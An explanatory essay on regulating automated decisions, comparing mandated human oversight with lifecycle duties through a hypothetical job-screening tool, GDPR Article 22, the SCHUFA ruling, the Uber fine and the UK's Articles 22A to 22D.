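# Mandated human oversight versus lifecycle duties in AI regulation

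## Two ways to regulate automated decisions

Employers, banks and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit. A decision about a person is usually called automated if software makes it outright, or if it rests heavily on a score, ranking or recommendation from software. Legislators have two main ways of regulating such decisions. A human-oversight mandate requires a person to make, approve or review the decision, or to be able to stop it. Lifecycle duties apply to the organisations that build and use the software, from its design until it is retired. They typically include testing, documentation, monitoring and an impact assessment, which is a written study of the harm the software may do. The two kinds of rule come from different branches of law, and they place the work, and often the blame, on different people.

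### One applicant among 10,000

Suppose a company sells a screening tool that gives every job application a score from 0 to 100. An employer buys it and runs it on 10,000 applicants. The employer's recruiter sees the scores and decides whom to interview. One applicant would have done the job well, but she spent two years looking after a parent, and the tool lowers the score for gaps in a CV. She scores 41 and gets a rejection email.

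The company that built the tool is the developer, which EU law calls the provider. The employer is the deployer. The recruiter is the reviewer, whose job is to check, approve or override the tool's output, and the applicant is the affected person. Real supply chains are often longer, but the EU AI Act, the bloc's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is built around much the same roles. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2026), describes the law's underlying picture as AI "developed by one actor and used by another, for a particular purpose". It adds that this picture breaks down for general-purpose systems. If the employer had asked an ordinary chatbot to rank the same 10,000 CVs, the chatbot's seller might never have offered it as a hiring tool.

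Problems can arise in three phases. During design, the developer chooses training data and tests the tool. During deployment, the employer sets it up and runs it on applicants. Post-deployment begins once decisions have gone out, when people complain and results accumulate for review.

| Phase | What goes wrong | What a human-oversight mandate can require | What lifecycle duties can require |
|---|---|---|---|
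| Design | The developer trains the tool on past hires, few of whom had career gaps | The developer builds in a way to inspect and override scores | The developer tests for unfair effects, records the results and tells buyers about the tool's limits |
| Deployment | The applicant scores 41 and nobody opens her file | A recruiter with time and authority looks at her application before she gets a rejection | The employer assesses the likely harm beforehand and uses the tool as the developer instructs |
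| Post-deployment | She complains, and gets a standard reply | A person reconsiders her case | Developer and employer track outcomes, then repair or withdraw the tool |

The phases can overlap. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on how to classify human involvement in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that the deployer has its own design phase while the developer's product is already running. The employer picks a cut-off score, watches the results and adjusts the score. A bad cut-off is the employer's mistake even if the developer's tests were flawless.

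Mandated oversight works mostly on individual cases, while lifecycle duties work on the tool and therefore affect everyone it scores. If the recruiter opens the applicant's file and sees the reason for the gap, she can put that person back on the list, but she may never learn that 200 others lost points the same way. A test of all 10,000 scores could reveal those 200, but it would not by itself get any of them an interview. Reading every application at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, or nearly five months of one recruiter's work, and the employer presumably bought the tool to save that time.

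### In the loop and on the loop

Two common terms describe the recruiter's possible roles. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes much the same distinction, between people who form an active part of the system's operating cycle and supervisors who step in only when necessary. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission add a looser arrangement, human in command, in which someone decides whether and when to use the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, gives the example of software that decides pay rises, where the person in command checks that the overall pattern meets some standard of parity without looking at individual rises.

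Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use "in the loop" loosely, both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is a gate, a necessary step in the process, and is in the loop. If the decision is made anyway, the person is at most a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed for it to run. An influential scale of automation from 2000 does not mark this distinction. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, while Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind.

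If the software holds every rejection until the recruiter clicks "confirm", she is in the loop, even if she clicks 400 times an hour and reads nothing. If the rejection emails go out at midnight unless she stops one, she is on the loop. Neither position guarantees that she helps the applicant. Lawyers call approving the output without real examination rubber-stamping. They contrast it with meaningful human involvement, which requires someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves everything. That seems logically right, but only experiments can show how often either kind of supervisor catches mistakes.

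The label also depends on which decision it describes. Suppose the recruiter chooses interviewees from the 500 highest scores and never opens the other 9,500 files. She is in the loop for every invitation, but nobody is in the loop for the rejection of the applicant with 41 points, whose file is among the 9,500. The employer could still truthfully say that a human picks everyone it interviews. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car that needs the driver's approval to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic.

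People on the loop can also intervene at different times. The recruiter might stop an email before it goes out. A manager might instead read through last month's rejections and have the scoring adjusted, which helps only later applicants. Or the employer might set limits in advance, such as barring the tool from rejecting anyone over a career gap alone. Baum and Laux count all of these as human involvement on the loop. But a monthly check of past decisions is hard to tell apart from the monitoring that lifecycle duties require, so the two approaches overlap more than the debate about them suggests.

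EU legislators have used people as a safeguard at several points in automated decision-making. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), distinguish oversight, where a person supervises the system, from intervention, where a person steps in when automation fails, and review, where a person handles a complaint afterwards. On online platforms, for example, the initial decision to remove a post may be fully automated, but qualified staff must take part once the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that the drafters of these rules have been clear about what the person is for. The purpose might be to reduce errors or to provide something else, such as legitimacy, and a reviewer who serves one purpose may be useless for the other.

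### Explaining, correcting, paying

Constantino (2025) notes in *Accountable AI* that legal scholars use "accountability" to mean responsibility, answerability or liability, and that the AI Act does not define it. For the rejected applicant, it means three things. She wants someone to explain why she got 41 points. She wants someone to correct the result by reopening her application and, preferably, repairing the tool. She may also want someone to pay a regulator's fine or damages.

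An organisation can meet one of these demands and fail another. Constantino describes two government systems that courts held unlawful. The Dutch authorities used SyRI, a system that linked citizens' records to flag possible benefit fraud, without disclosing how it worked, so the people it flagged could get no proper explanation. From 2016, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with annual tax data and raised a debt against anyone who could not prove the calculation wrong. The government eventually had to return the money, but only after a court ruling in November 2019, three years into the scheme.

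In the hiring case, the ability to explain the decision and the power to correct it are split between different parties. The recruiter can say that she followed the score, but not why it was 41. The developer may be able to work that out, but it made no decision about this applicant. The employer could reopen the application but has no particular reason to think anything went wrong. The software has no legal capacity, as Constantino stresses, which leaves developers and deployers as the parties to hold responsible. An accountability gap exists when someone is harmed and nobody has to explain the decision, correct it or pay compensation. Either kind of rule could leave such a gap. An oversight mandate gives the applicant a named person to hold accountable, but that person may have had no real power over the outcome. Lifecycle duties bind organisations that may owe reports to a regulator but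 nothing to the applicant.

### From a French scandal and from lifts and toys

The human-oversight mandate began in France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to the uproar over SAFARI, a government project to link all the data the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. The bill that followed at first barred only courts and public authorities from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions before passing the law in 1978. It also set a stricter rule for courts, which could not base such a judgment even partly on an automated personality profile.

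Hardly any such systems existed in France at the time, but the legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and were looking ahead. They worried that decisions would lose their humane character, though they granted that human decisions are fallible too. Accountability was also part of their argument from the start, as they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

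Few countries copied the French rule before the EU adopted it in the 1995 Data Protection Directive; *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) counts fewer than a handful. The directive obliged every member state to grant a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" of data that evaluates a person, such as their performance at work or creditworthiness. When the European Commission proposed the rule, it worried that people would lose their influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone, and that human decision-makers would defer too much to output that looked objective. The second concern doesn't fit the text well, because it involves a human who takes part but defers to the machine, whereas "solely" suggests that no human takes part. Whether the rule covers a recruiter who merely approves the machine's output has been disputed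 ever since.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 replaced the directive and carried the rule over into its Article 22. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to restrict significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text kept only "solely". Parliament's wording might have made a large difference to the applicant, because the recruiter saw the scores and the decision was therefore arguably not based solely on automated processing.

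The EU's lifecycle duties come from its law on products such as lifts and toys. In 2008 the EU set up the New Legislative Framework, under which a maker must show through a conformity assessment that a product meets essential safety requirements before selling it. The maker then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product across the EU, and national market surveillance authorities monitor products once they are on sale. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this procedure to high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, terms in the Act such as "provider" and "substantial modification" also take their legal meaning from a 2008 decision on product rules.

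Kaminski and Selbst think the borrowing was in some ways a poor fit, because the Act treats AI systems like elevators or children's toys when many of them are closer to bureaucratic procedures for deciding about people. The Act also leaves enforcement largely to market surveillance authorities and gives individuals few rights. The rejected applicant can complain to a data protection authority and go to court under the GDPR, but she has much less recourse under the AI Act. The objection has force, although they acknowledge that the drafters counted on the GDPR and other laws to supply the missing remedies.

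The two approaches have since converged to some extent. The AI Act includes a human-oversight requirement among its product rules, and *The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) describes the result as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection that can fail if it ignores how differently the two traditions work. Djeffal reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a duty to design automated systems around people's rights and to assess their effects fully. That would make the old French rule a kind of lifecycle duty as well, though other scholars read the article more narrowly.

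### Where the main burden falls

Legislators can combine the two approaches. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) urge policymakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), similarly says in its guidance that oversight's success depends largely on its design, that oversight needs training and technical safeguards to support it, and that it should be heavier where the risk to people is higher. If that is right, requiring human oversight without supporting duties would achieve little.

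Still, legislators have to decide whether the law should rely mainly on a person who checks the decision or on duties that bind the developer and the deployer for as long as the system is in use. An employer that must have someone read 10,000 files will spend on recruiters, while one that must test and monitor its tool will spend on auditors and engineers. Few will spend generously on both unless the law makes them. Some legislators, including Colorado's, have replaced one approach with the other. The choice depends partly on evidence about how often reviewers catch the machine's errors and whether the duties change what companies do. It also depends on who owes the applicant with 41 points an explanation, a second look or compensation.

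## The case for requiring a human in the decision

Supporters of mandated human oversight have at least five reasons for it. They think that a machine alone should not decide a person's fate (dignity), and that statistics miss unusual cases (individual justice). They want appeals to reach someone who can listen and change the result (contestability), and they want an identifiable person behind each decision (answerability). Finally, a regulator can check, without auditing a model, whether anyone reviewed a case (enforceability). Some of these reasons support requiring a person in every decision and others only on appeal, and some lose their force if reviewers are bad at the job.

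### Dignity

In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the law professor Frank Pasquale makes the dignity argument for human decision-makers. He imagines a disability scheme that pays claimants an extra $20 a month if they let the state search their social media for signs that they are fit to work. A machine-learning program decides, and nobody hears appeals. Pasquale thinks this would offend a claimant's dignity even if she could reapply the next day, because so grave a decision needs a person's judgment. He argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process includes a chance to explain oneself, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal, and that claimants should not be able to waive these rights.

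The case for requiring a human assumes that whoever decides must be able to grasp what the person affected stands to lose. Pasquale takes this idea partly from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who call it role-reversibility. In a democracy, they argue, the person who judges could have been the person judged, and should be subject to the same process. Software can't meet this condition because it has nothing to lose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value role-reversibility in itself, even if it makes decisions no more accurate.

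This argument only partly fits hiring. An employer owes applicants less than a state owes its citizens, and missing an interview is less serious than losing a disability benefit. Role-reversibility is easy to satisfy, though, since most recruiters have themselves been rejected for jobs. If the argument applies to hiring at all, it requires a person in every rejection, because by the time of an appeal a machine has already rejected the applicant. It also rules out rubber-stamping. Pasquale cites a US Supreme Court case, *Morgan v. United States*, for the principle that the one who hears must be the one who decides. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" 400 times an hour spends nine seconds on each applicant, which seems too little to respect the applicant's dignity.

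### Individual justice

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) takes individual justice to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. The paper argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this. A score of 41 is a generalisation because the tool produces it by comparing the applicant with people in its data. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly contrasts law, which traditionally earned its credibility by examining the individual closely, with predictive algorithms, which draw theirs from whole populations.

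The law professor Danielle Citron reaches a similar conclusion from the difference between rules and standards. Legislators set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance, whereas a standard, such as a duty to drive with care, has to be interpreted case by case. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software fixes the outcome for every set of facts in advance, so an agency that automates has chosen to govern by rules. She accepts that choice where consistency matters more than discretion, but wants a human to decide where people may plead extenuating circumstances that software can't anticipate.

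Citron was writing about benefits systems that programmers had coded by hand. Her point about unanticipated facts has weakened, because a language model can now read a cover letter and take account of a parent's illness even if no programmer planned for it. Binns's claim has weakened less, because it concerns the kind of judgment involved rather than how much information the software can process. But recruiters may not meet his standard either, since someone who has read thousands of CVs probably has general opinions about people with career gaps.

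This argument is meant for people like the applicant with 41 points. But nobody knows beforehand which of the 9,500 unopened files contain an explanation as good as hers, so individual justice seems to require a person in every decision, or at least in every rejection, unless applicants come forward themselves.

Binns also raises two difficulties. First, individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination. If the recruiter reinstates this applicant but not the 200 others who lost points the same way, she does justice to one person but treats similar cases differently. Second, people may receive unequal amounts of human judgment. If the recruiter reads only the top 500 files, only the applicants whom the tool already favours receive human judgment.

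### Contestability

Citron's examples show why people need a way to challenge a computer's decision. Colorado's benefits software applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. The system kept no record of the rules it had applied, so claimants could hardly dispute them. Citron wants such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step. She also wants hearing officers to be trained about computer error and to explain in writing how far they relied on the machine. Her support for human review is somewhat guarded, and she asks for these safeguards because she expects officers to presume that the computer is right.

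Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals concentrated on system-wide duties such as audits and impact assessments. They also want individuals to have a right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies. Large private contestation schemes already exist. US law, for example, lets cardholders dispute credit card charges. Kaminski and Urban sort such schemes by how precisely the law fixes their content in advance, and by whether they emphasise procedure or substantive rights. Both distinctions matter to the rejected applicant, because a vague procedural right might get her the standard reply again, while a substantive right might forbid the employer to count years of caring against her.

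In November 2020, Canada's federal privacy commissioner recommended a right to contest AI decisions, Kaminski and Urban report. The Council of Europe's amended data protection convention gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as a right to know why the government is making a decision and an opportunity to challenge it, adapted to the capacities of the people affected. They regard it as a constitutional requirement across much of American government.

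Contestability requires human review only on appeal, so it takes far less staff time than the review that dignity or individual justice requires. If one in 20 of the 9,500 rejected applicants appealed, a recruiter could spend half an hour on each of the 475 cases in about 240 hours. Spending five minutes on every rejection would take nearly 800 hours. But an applicant can appeal only if she knows that software scored her and roughly why, which she can't learn from an email reading "we had many strong candidates."

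The listener also may not have to be human. The employer could let a second AI model read complaints and raise scores. If that model gave weight to her explanation and had the authority to reinstate her, she would have a hearing and a real chance of changing the result. Someone who still insists on a person needs another reason, probably dignity or answerability.

### Answerability

The French legislators of the 1970s feared that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Pasquale has the same worry about courts and agencies. He says that people must take responsibility for the legal system's critical decisions instead of gathering data for "more authoritative machines". He cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that companies could use robots as liability shields if the law treated robots as persons. The blame would then stop at a robot, which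 cannot feel blame or be truly punished.

In *Human rights in the loop*, Tom Crick (2026), a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, connects this to a 2018 philosophical account of control. Under that account, people must be able to trace a system's behaviour to someone who understands their own role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. Crick also quotes the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which said in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be independent as well as informed, so that they form their own view.

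A recruiter who reads the file and signs the rejection can tell the applicant why, while one who only followed the tool's score may be blamed for what others decided. The manager who bought the tool and chose the cut-off could instead sign for all 9,500 rejections, and she would be answering for choices she made. Answerability therefore requires a named person to be responsible for every decision, but it doesn't require a person to make each one.

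### Enforceability

Human review looks much easier to check than a model's fairness, because checking fairness requires data, statisticians and agreement on what counts as unfair. An inspector can pick 50 rejections and ask who handled each one, what that person saw, how long the review took and whether the reviewer had the power to reverse the result. Among the writers here, Citron comes closest to this argument. She presents the written reasons and audit trails she proposes mainly as protection for claimants and an aid to judicial review, but a regulator could use the same records.

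The premise is only half right. The inspector can easily establish that someone opened a file, and a log showing 400 confirmations an hour would be strong evidence against real review. It is much harder to establish whether the recruiter thought about what she read. If she overrode the tool in none of 10,000 cases, she may have been approving its results without thinking, or the tool may have been good. An employer could also tell its staff to leave each file open for five minutes. The committee's test of an informed and independent view measures oversight better than a log entry does, but it loses most of the ease of enforcement that made the mandate attractive. Nor does ease of enforcement favor review of every decision over review on appeal, because an inspector can sample appeals just as easily.

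### Huq's objection

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, but his paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) begins with the worries that lead people to demand one. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, has urged patients to insist on human medical judgment over technological assessment. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she could not get federal housing assistance until one conscientious person discovered the error.

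Huq doesn't dispute that a human helped Taylor, but he argues that legislators can't infer from her case what would happen if everybody had a right to human review. In his view, machines usually make fewer errors than people at tasks both can perform, and a reviewer will introduce new mistakes while correcting old ones. He cites probation officers whose overrides made risk predictions less accurate, and federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply after the Supreme Court gave them more freedom to depart from a formula in 2005. The sentencing example is weaker than it looks, because wider differences don't necessarily make sentences less just, and Huq concedes in a footnote that disparity alone doesn't prove a flaw.

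He also does not think people are easier to understand than machines, because other minds are black boxes too, and a tester can at least rerun a machine with one input changed. On dignity, he notes that a stranger's hurried judgment can be humiliating, and that some people may prefer an impersonal process.

Restricting review to appeals doesn't satisfy him either. He expects wealth, education and class to predict who appeals, and reviewers have no easy way to tell whether someone who persists was actually wronged. In his Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents successfully contesting low grades that their children deserved. The employer would face the same problem, because if it has 500 interview slots, every applicant it wrongly reinstates takes a slot from a better candidate.

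Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. He uses "well-calibrated" to mean that the tool does not rely on flawed training data, meets the industry's usual performance standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of success do succeed. He would spend money on testing and repairing the tool instead of on reviewing individual cases.

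A right to a well-calibrated decision would help the 200 applicants who lost points over career gaps more than a right to appeal, which most of them would never use. The tool would probably fail Huq's test, because its training data contains so few such gaps. But the employer would struggle to see this in its own results, since it never learns how the 9,500 people it rejected would have done in the job. In hiring, the right may therefore be hardest to verify for the people who need it most. Huq says that employers should abandon machine evaluation if nothing measurable tracks job performance. He counts hiring among the decisions that machines can feasibly make, though his argument concerns the state and not private employers.

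### Replies to Huq

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that comparing flawed humans with machines overlooks how automation changes the decision. Automation favours quantifiable information over qualitative information, and it leaves out emotional and moral considerations that matter in judging people. On this view, a lower error rate may mean only that the machine is better at answering an easier question. But Solove and Matsumi also concede that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Their argument is therefore a much stronger case for having a recruiter read applications from scratch than for having one check an algorithm's scores.

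Another reply is that individual challenges help to repair the system. Citron argues that a hearing about one child's lost Medicaid cover might justify paying an expert to examine the software if the expert could find an error affecting thousands of other people. The employer could likewise learn from our applicant's complaint that the tool penalises carers. Huq accepts that individual review might help to diagnose systemic problems, but he objects to treating it as the main remedy.

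The law can also combine a individual right to challenge decisions with rules for the whole system. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) asked for regulators to test scoring systems and for individuals to have meaningful opportunities to challenge the results. Kaminski and Urban likewise propose the right to contest as an addition to systemic rules. Combining them answers Huq's claim that a human decision is the wrong remedy for a bad tool, but not his claim that appeals add errors. An employer could reduce those errors by reviewing every rejection that involved a career gap once a few such appeals had succeeded, so that people who hadn't complained would benefit too.

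A further argument, about legitimacy, applies to public agencies. Agencies hold their powers largely because of their expertise and flexibility, and Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies can abandon both when they automate. They would limit agencies to tools that strengthen those qualities rather than ban the technology. An employer doesn't need to justify its authority this way, so the argument offers little support for requiring a human in hiring decisions.

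### If reviewers are often wrong

If reviewers overturned as many correct decisions as they fixed wrong ones, the argument from individual justice would lose most of its force in practice, even if Binns is right that only people can provide it. The applicant with 41 points gains nothing from a recruiter who opens her file and draws the same wrong conclusion from the gap. The argument from contestability would also be much weaker, since the point of an appeal is mainly to get the right result. An appeal might still have some value, because research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links a fair hearing to greater willingness to obey the law, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged that evidence.

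Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that reviewers' accuracy depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people they decide about, and that confident-looking AI output may discourage reviewers from asking anyone for advice. A recruiter who regularly spoke to rejected applicants might learn to interpret a career gap better than one who saw only scores.

Human reviewers would still be answerable for their decisions even if they often made mistakes. A recruiter who considered an application and got it wrong can still explain her reasoning and apologise, and her employer can still correct the decision. A reviewer without time or authority cannot answer for the decision in this way, because she has no reasoning of her own to explain. Regulators could still enforce the requirement easily, but that would be of little use if the requirement helped nobody.

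In Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's version, at least, the dignity argument depends least on accuracy and is the clearest argument for having a person in every serious decision. Its supporters have to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to have a human decide. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but gave in to community pressure in 2018 and went back to human decisions. The city then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade in time, but a legislator who relies on dignity now should be prepared to defend some mistakes that a machine would have avoided. Such mistakes are easier to defend in decisions about prison or the loss of a subsistence benefit than in the first round of a job application.

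## What the law accepts as human involvement

A law that relies on human involvement in decisions has to define what the person must do. Most current laws do this by restricting only decisions that software makes alone, so a person's involvement takes a decision outside the restriction. An employer that dislikes the restriction will naturally ask how little involvement is enough.

### Article 22, element by element

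The right under Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to solely automated decisions applies only if three conditions are met. The EU's Court of Justice set them out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court reads it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's work, finances, health or behaviour. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects, one of which is "e-recruiting practices without any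 human intervention". A rejected job applicant should therefore meet the third condition easily, and most of the argument is about the word "solely".

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The court calls this a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break the law even if no applicant objects. The exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her, or if she explicitly consents. Necessity is the exception most likely to apply in hiring. Guidelines issued in 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, give the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 10,000 applications could plausibly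 make the same argument.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The court expects any national law that authorises automation to provide the same three rights. Using sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, requires either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest. The applicant may also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 ruling, C-203/22, the court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo explains that an organisation claiming trade secrecy must put that claim to the authority or a court instead of refusing to answer.

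The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would turn the right into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the change, which had not become law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo still gave the old wording as the law in force.

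The Working Party also warned that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats that warning. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), from London's local-government innovation office and a law firm, cites the Working Party's view that human involvement has to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The Working Party's guidelines don't bind courts, but the SCHUFA ruling gave the warning some legal force.

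### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

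If SCHUFA's score didn't count as a decision, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could explain the score but hadn't made the lending decision, and the lender who made it didn't know how the score was produced. The applicant with 41 points is in much the same position, with the developer in SCHUFA's role and the employer in the lender's.

The CJEU held that the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges said that treating such a score as mere preparation would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. They did not ban credit scoring, but SCHUFA now needed one of that article's exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on scoring supplied one.

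The ruling makes token sign-off less useful. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads it to mean that any bank staff involved made no difference, since they followed the score almost every time. If the score was the decision, a clerk's signature on the refusal afterwards doesn't make it less automated.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond credit agencies. The judges stressed that three parties were involved and that only the agency could explain the score. An employer that runs a screening tool itself both produces the score and makes the decision. A court could still treat the score as the decision, because the reasoning about the score's determining role applies equally well, but the judgment doesn't settle this. "Draws strongly" is also vague. It surely covers a recruiter who interviews nobody below the cut-off, but it may not cover one who takes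 400 of her 500 interviewees from the top of the ranking and finds the other 100 by reading files.

### Uber and its drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority enforced Article 22 of the GDPR against Uber, which it said had involved no human in its decisions. It fined the company EUR 824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR after Meta's EUR 1.2 billion. The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

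The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports that the software flagged some drivers for detours it judged unnecessary and others for accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, and the authority says that Uber has since stopped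 the violations.

Uber disputes the findings, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. A spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) called the fine "disproportionate" and said that the company's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had yet given a final decision.

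How briefly a suspension lasted matters to whether its effect was significant, not to whether a human was involved. The dispute over permanent deactivations is more relevant here. If Uber can show that employees reviewed them, the court may have to decide what kind of review is enough. Until then, the case gives companies a strong reason to involve a person but little guidance on how much that person must do, so some might conclude that having an employee click "confirm" is enough.

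### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful" is thus in the British legislation, while the EU has it only in guidelines. Anyone who applies the definition must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

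In most cases, British law no longer prohibits solely automated decisions by default. Article 22B still restricts those that use sensitive data. It also bars them where the organisation's legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes the law has approved in advance. Otherwise an employer may let software reject applicants if, as Article 22C requires, it gives them information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

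Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. Ministers could therefore decide whether quick approval of a ranked list is enough, without needing a new Act.

The most detailed account of human involvement is currently in draft guidance, on which the ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) calls for a reviewer who understands the system's logic and limitations, considers the data behind the decision and has the authority to change it. The reviewer must do this for each person before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks aren't sufficient because they miss some people, and it isn't enough that humans designed the system.

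On recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that involvement must extend "to every candidate, not just those who score highly". By that standard, a recruiter who reads only the top 500 of 10,000 files has let the tool make 9,500 solely automated rejections. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

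The stricter standard that Crick describes comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the UK Parliament published on 14 September. Under that standard, a human's mere presence is not enough, and reviewers must be independent. The ICO's draft criteria don't mention independence. A well-trained recruiter who saw the score first and was influenced by it when reading the file could meet the ICO's criteria but fail the committee's test.

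The committee's findings are recommendations, not law. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and the government had two months to respond. Ministers could adopt the committee's test much sooner by using their powers under Article 22D.

### A duty to ask about the tool

Once a person is meaningfully involved, the Article 22C safeguards no longer apply, even if software heavily influenced the outcome. For public authorities, Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty covers such decisions. (He is not the Aziz Huq who opposes a general right to a human decision.)

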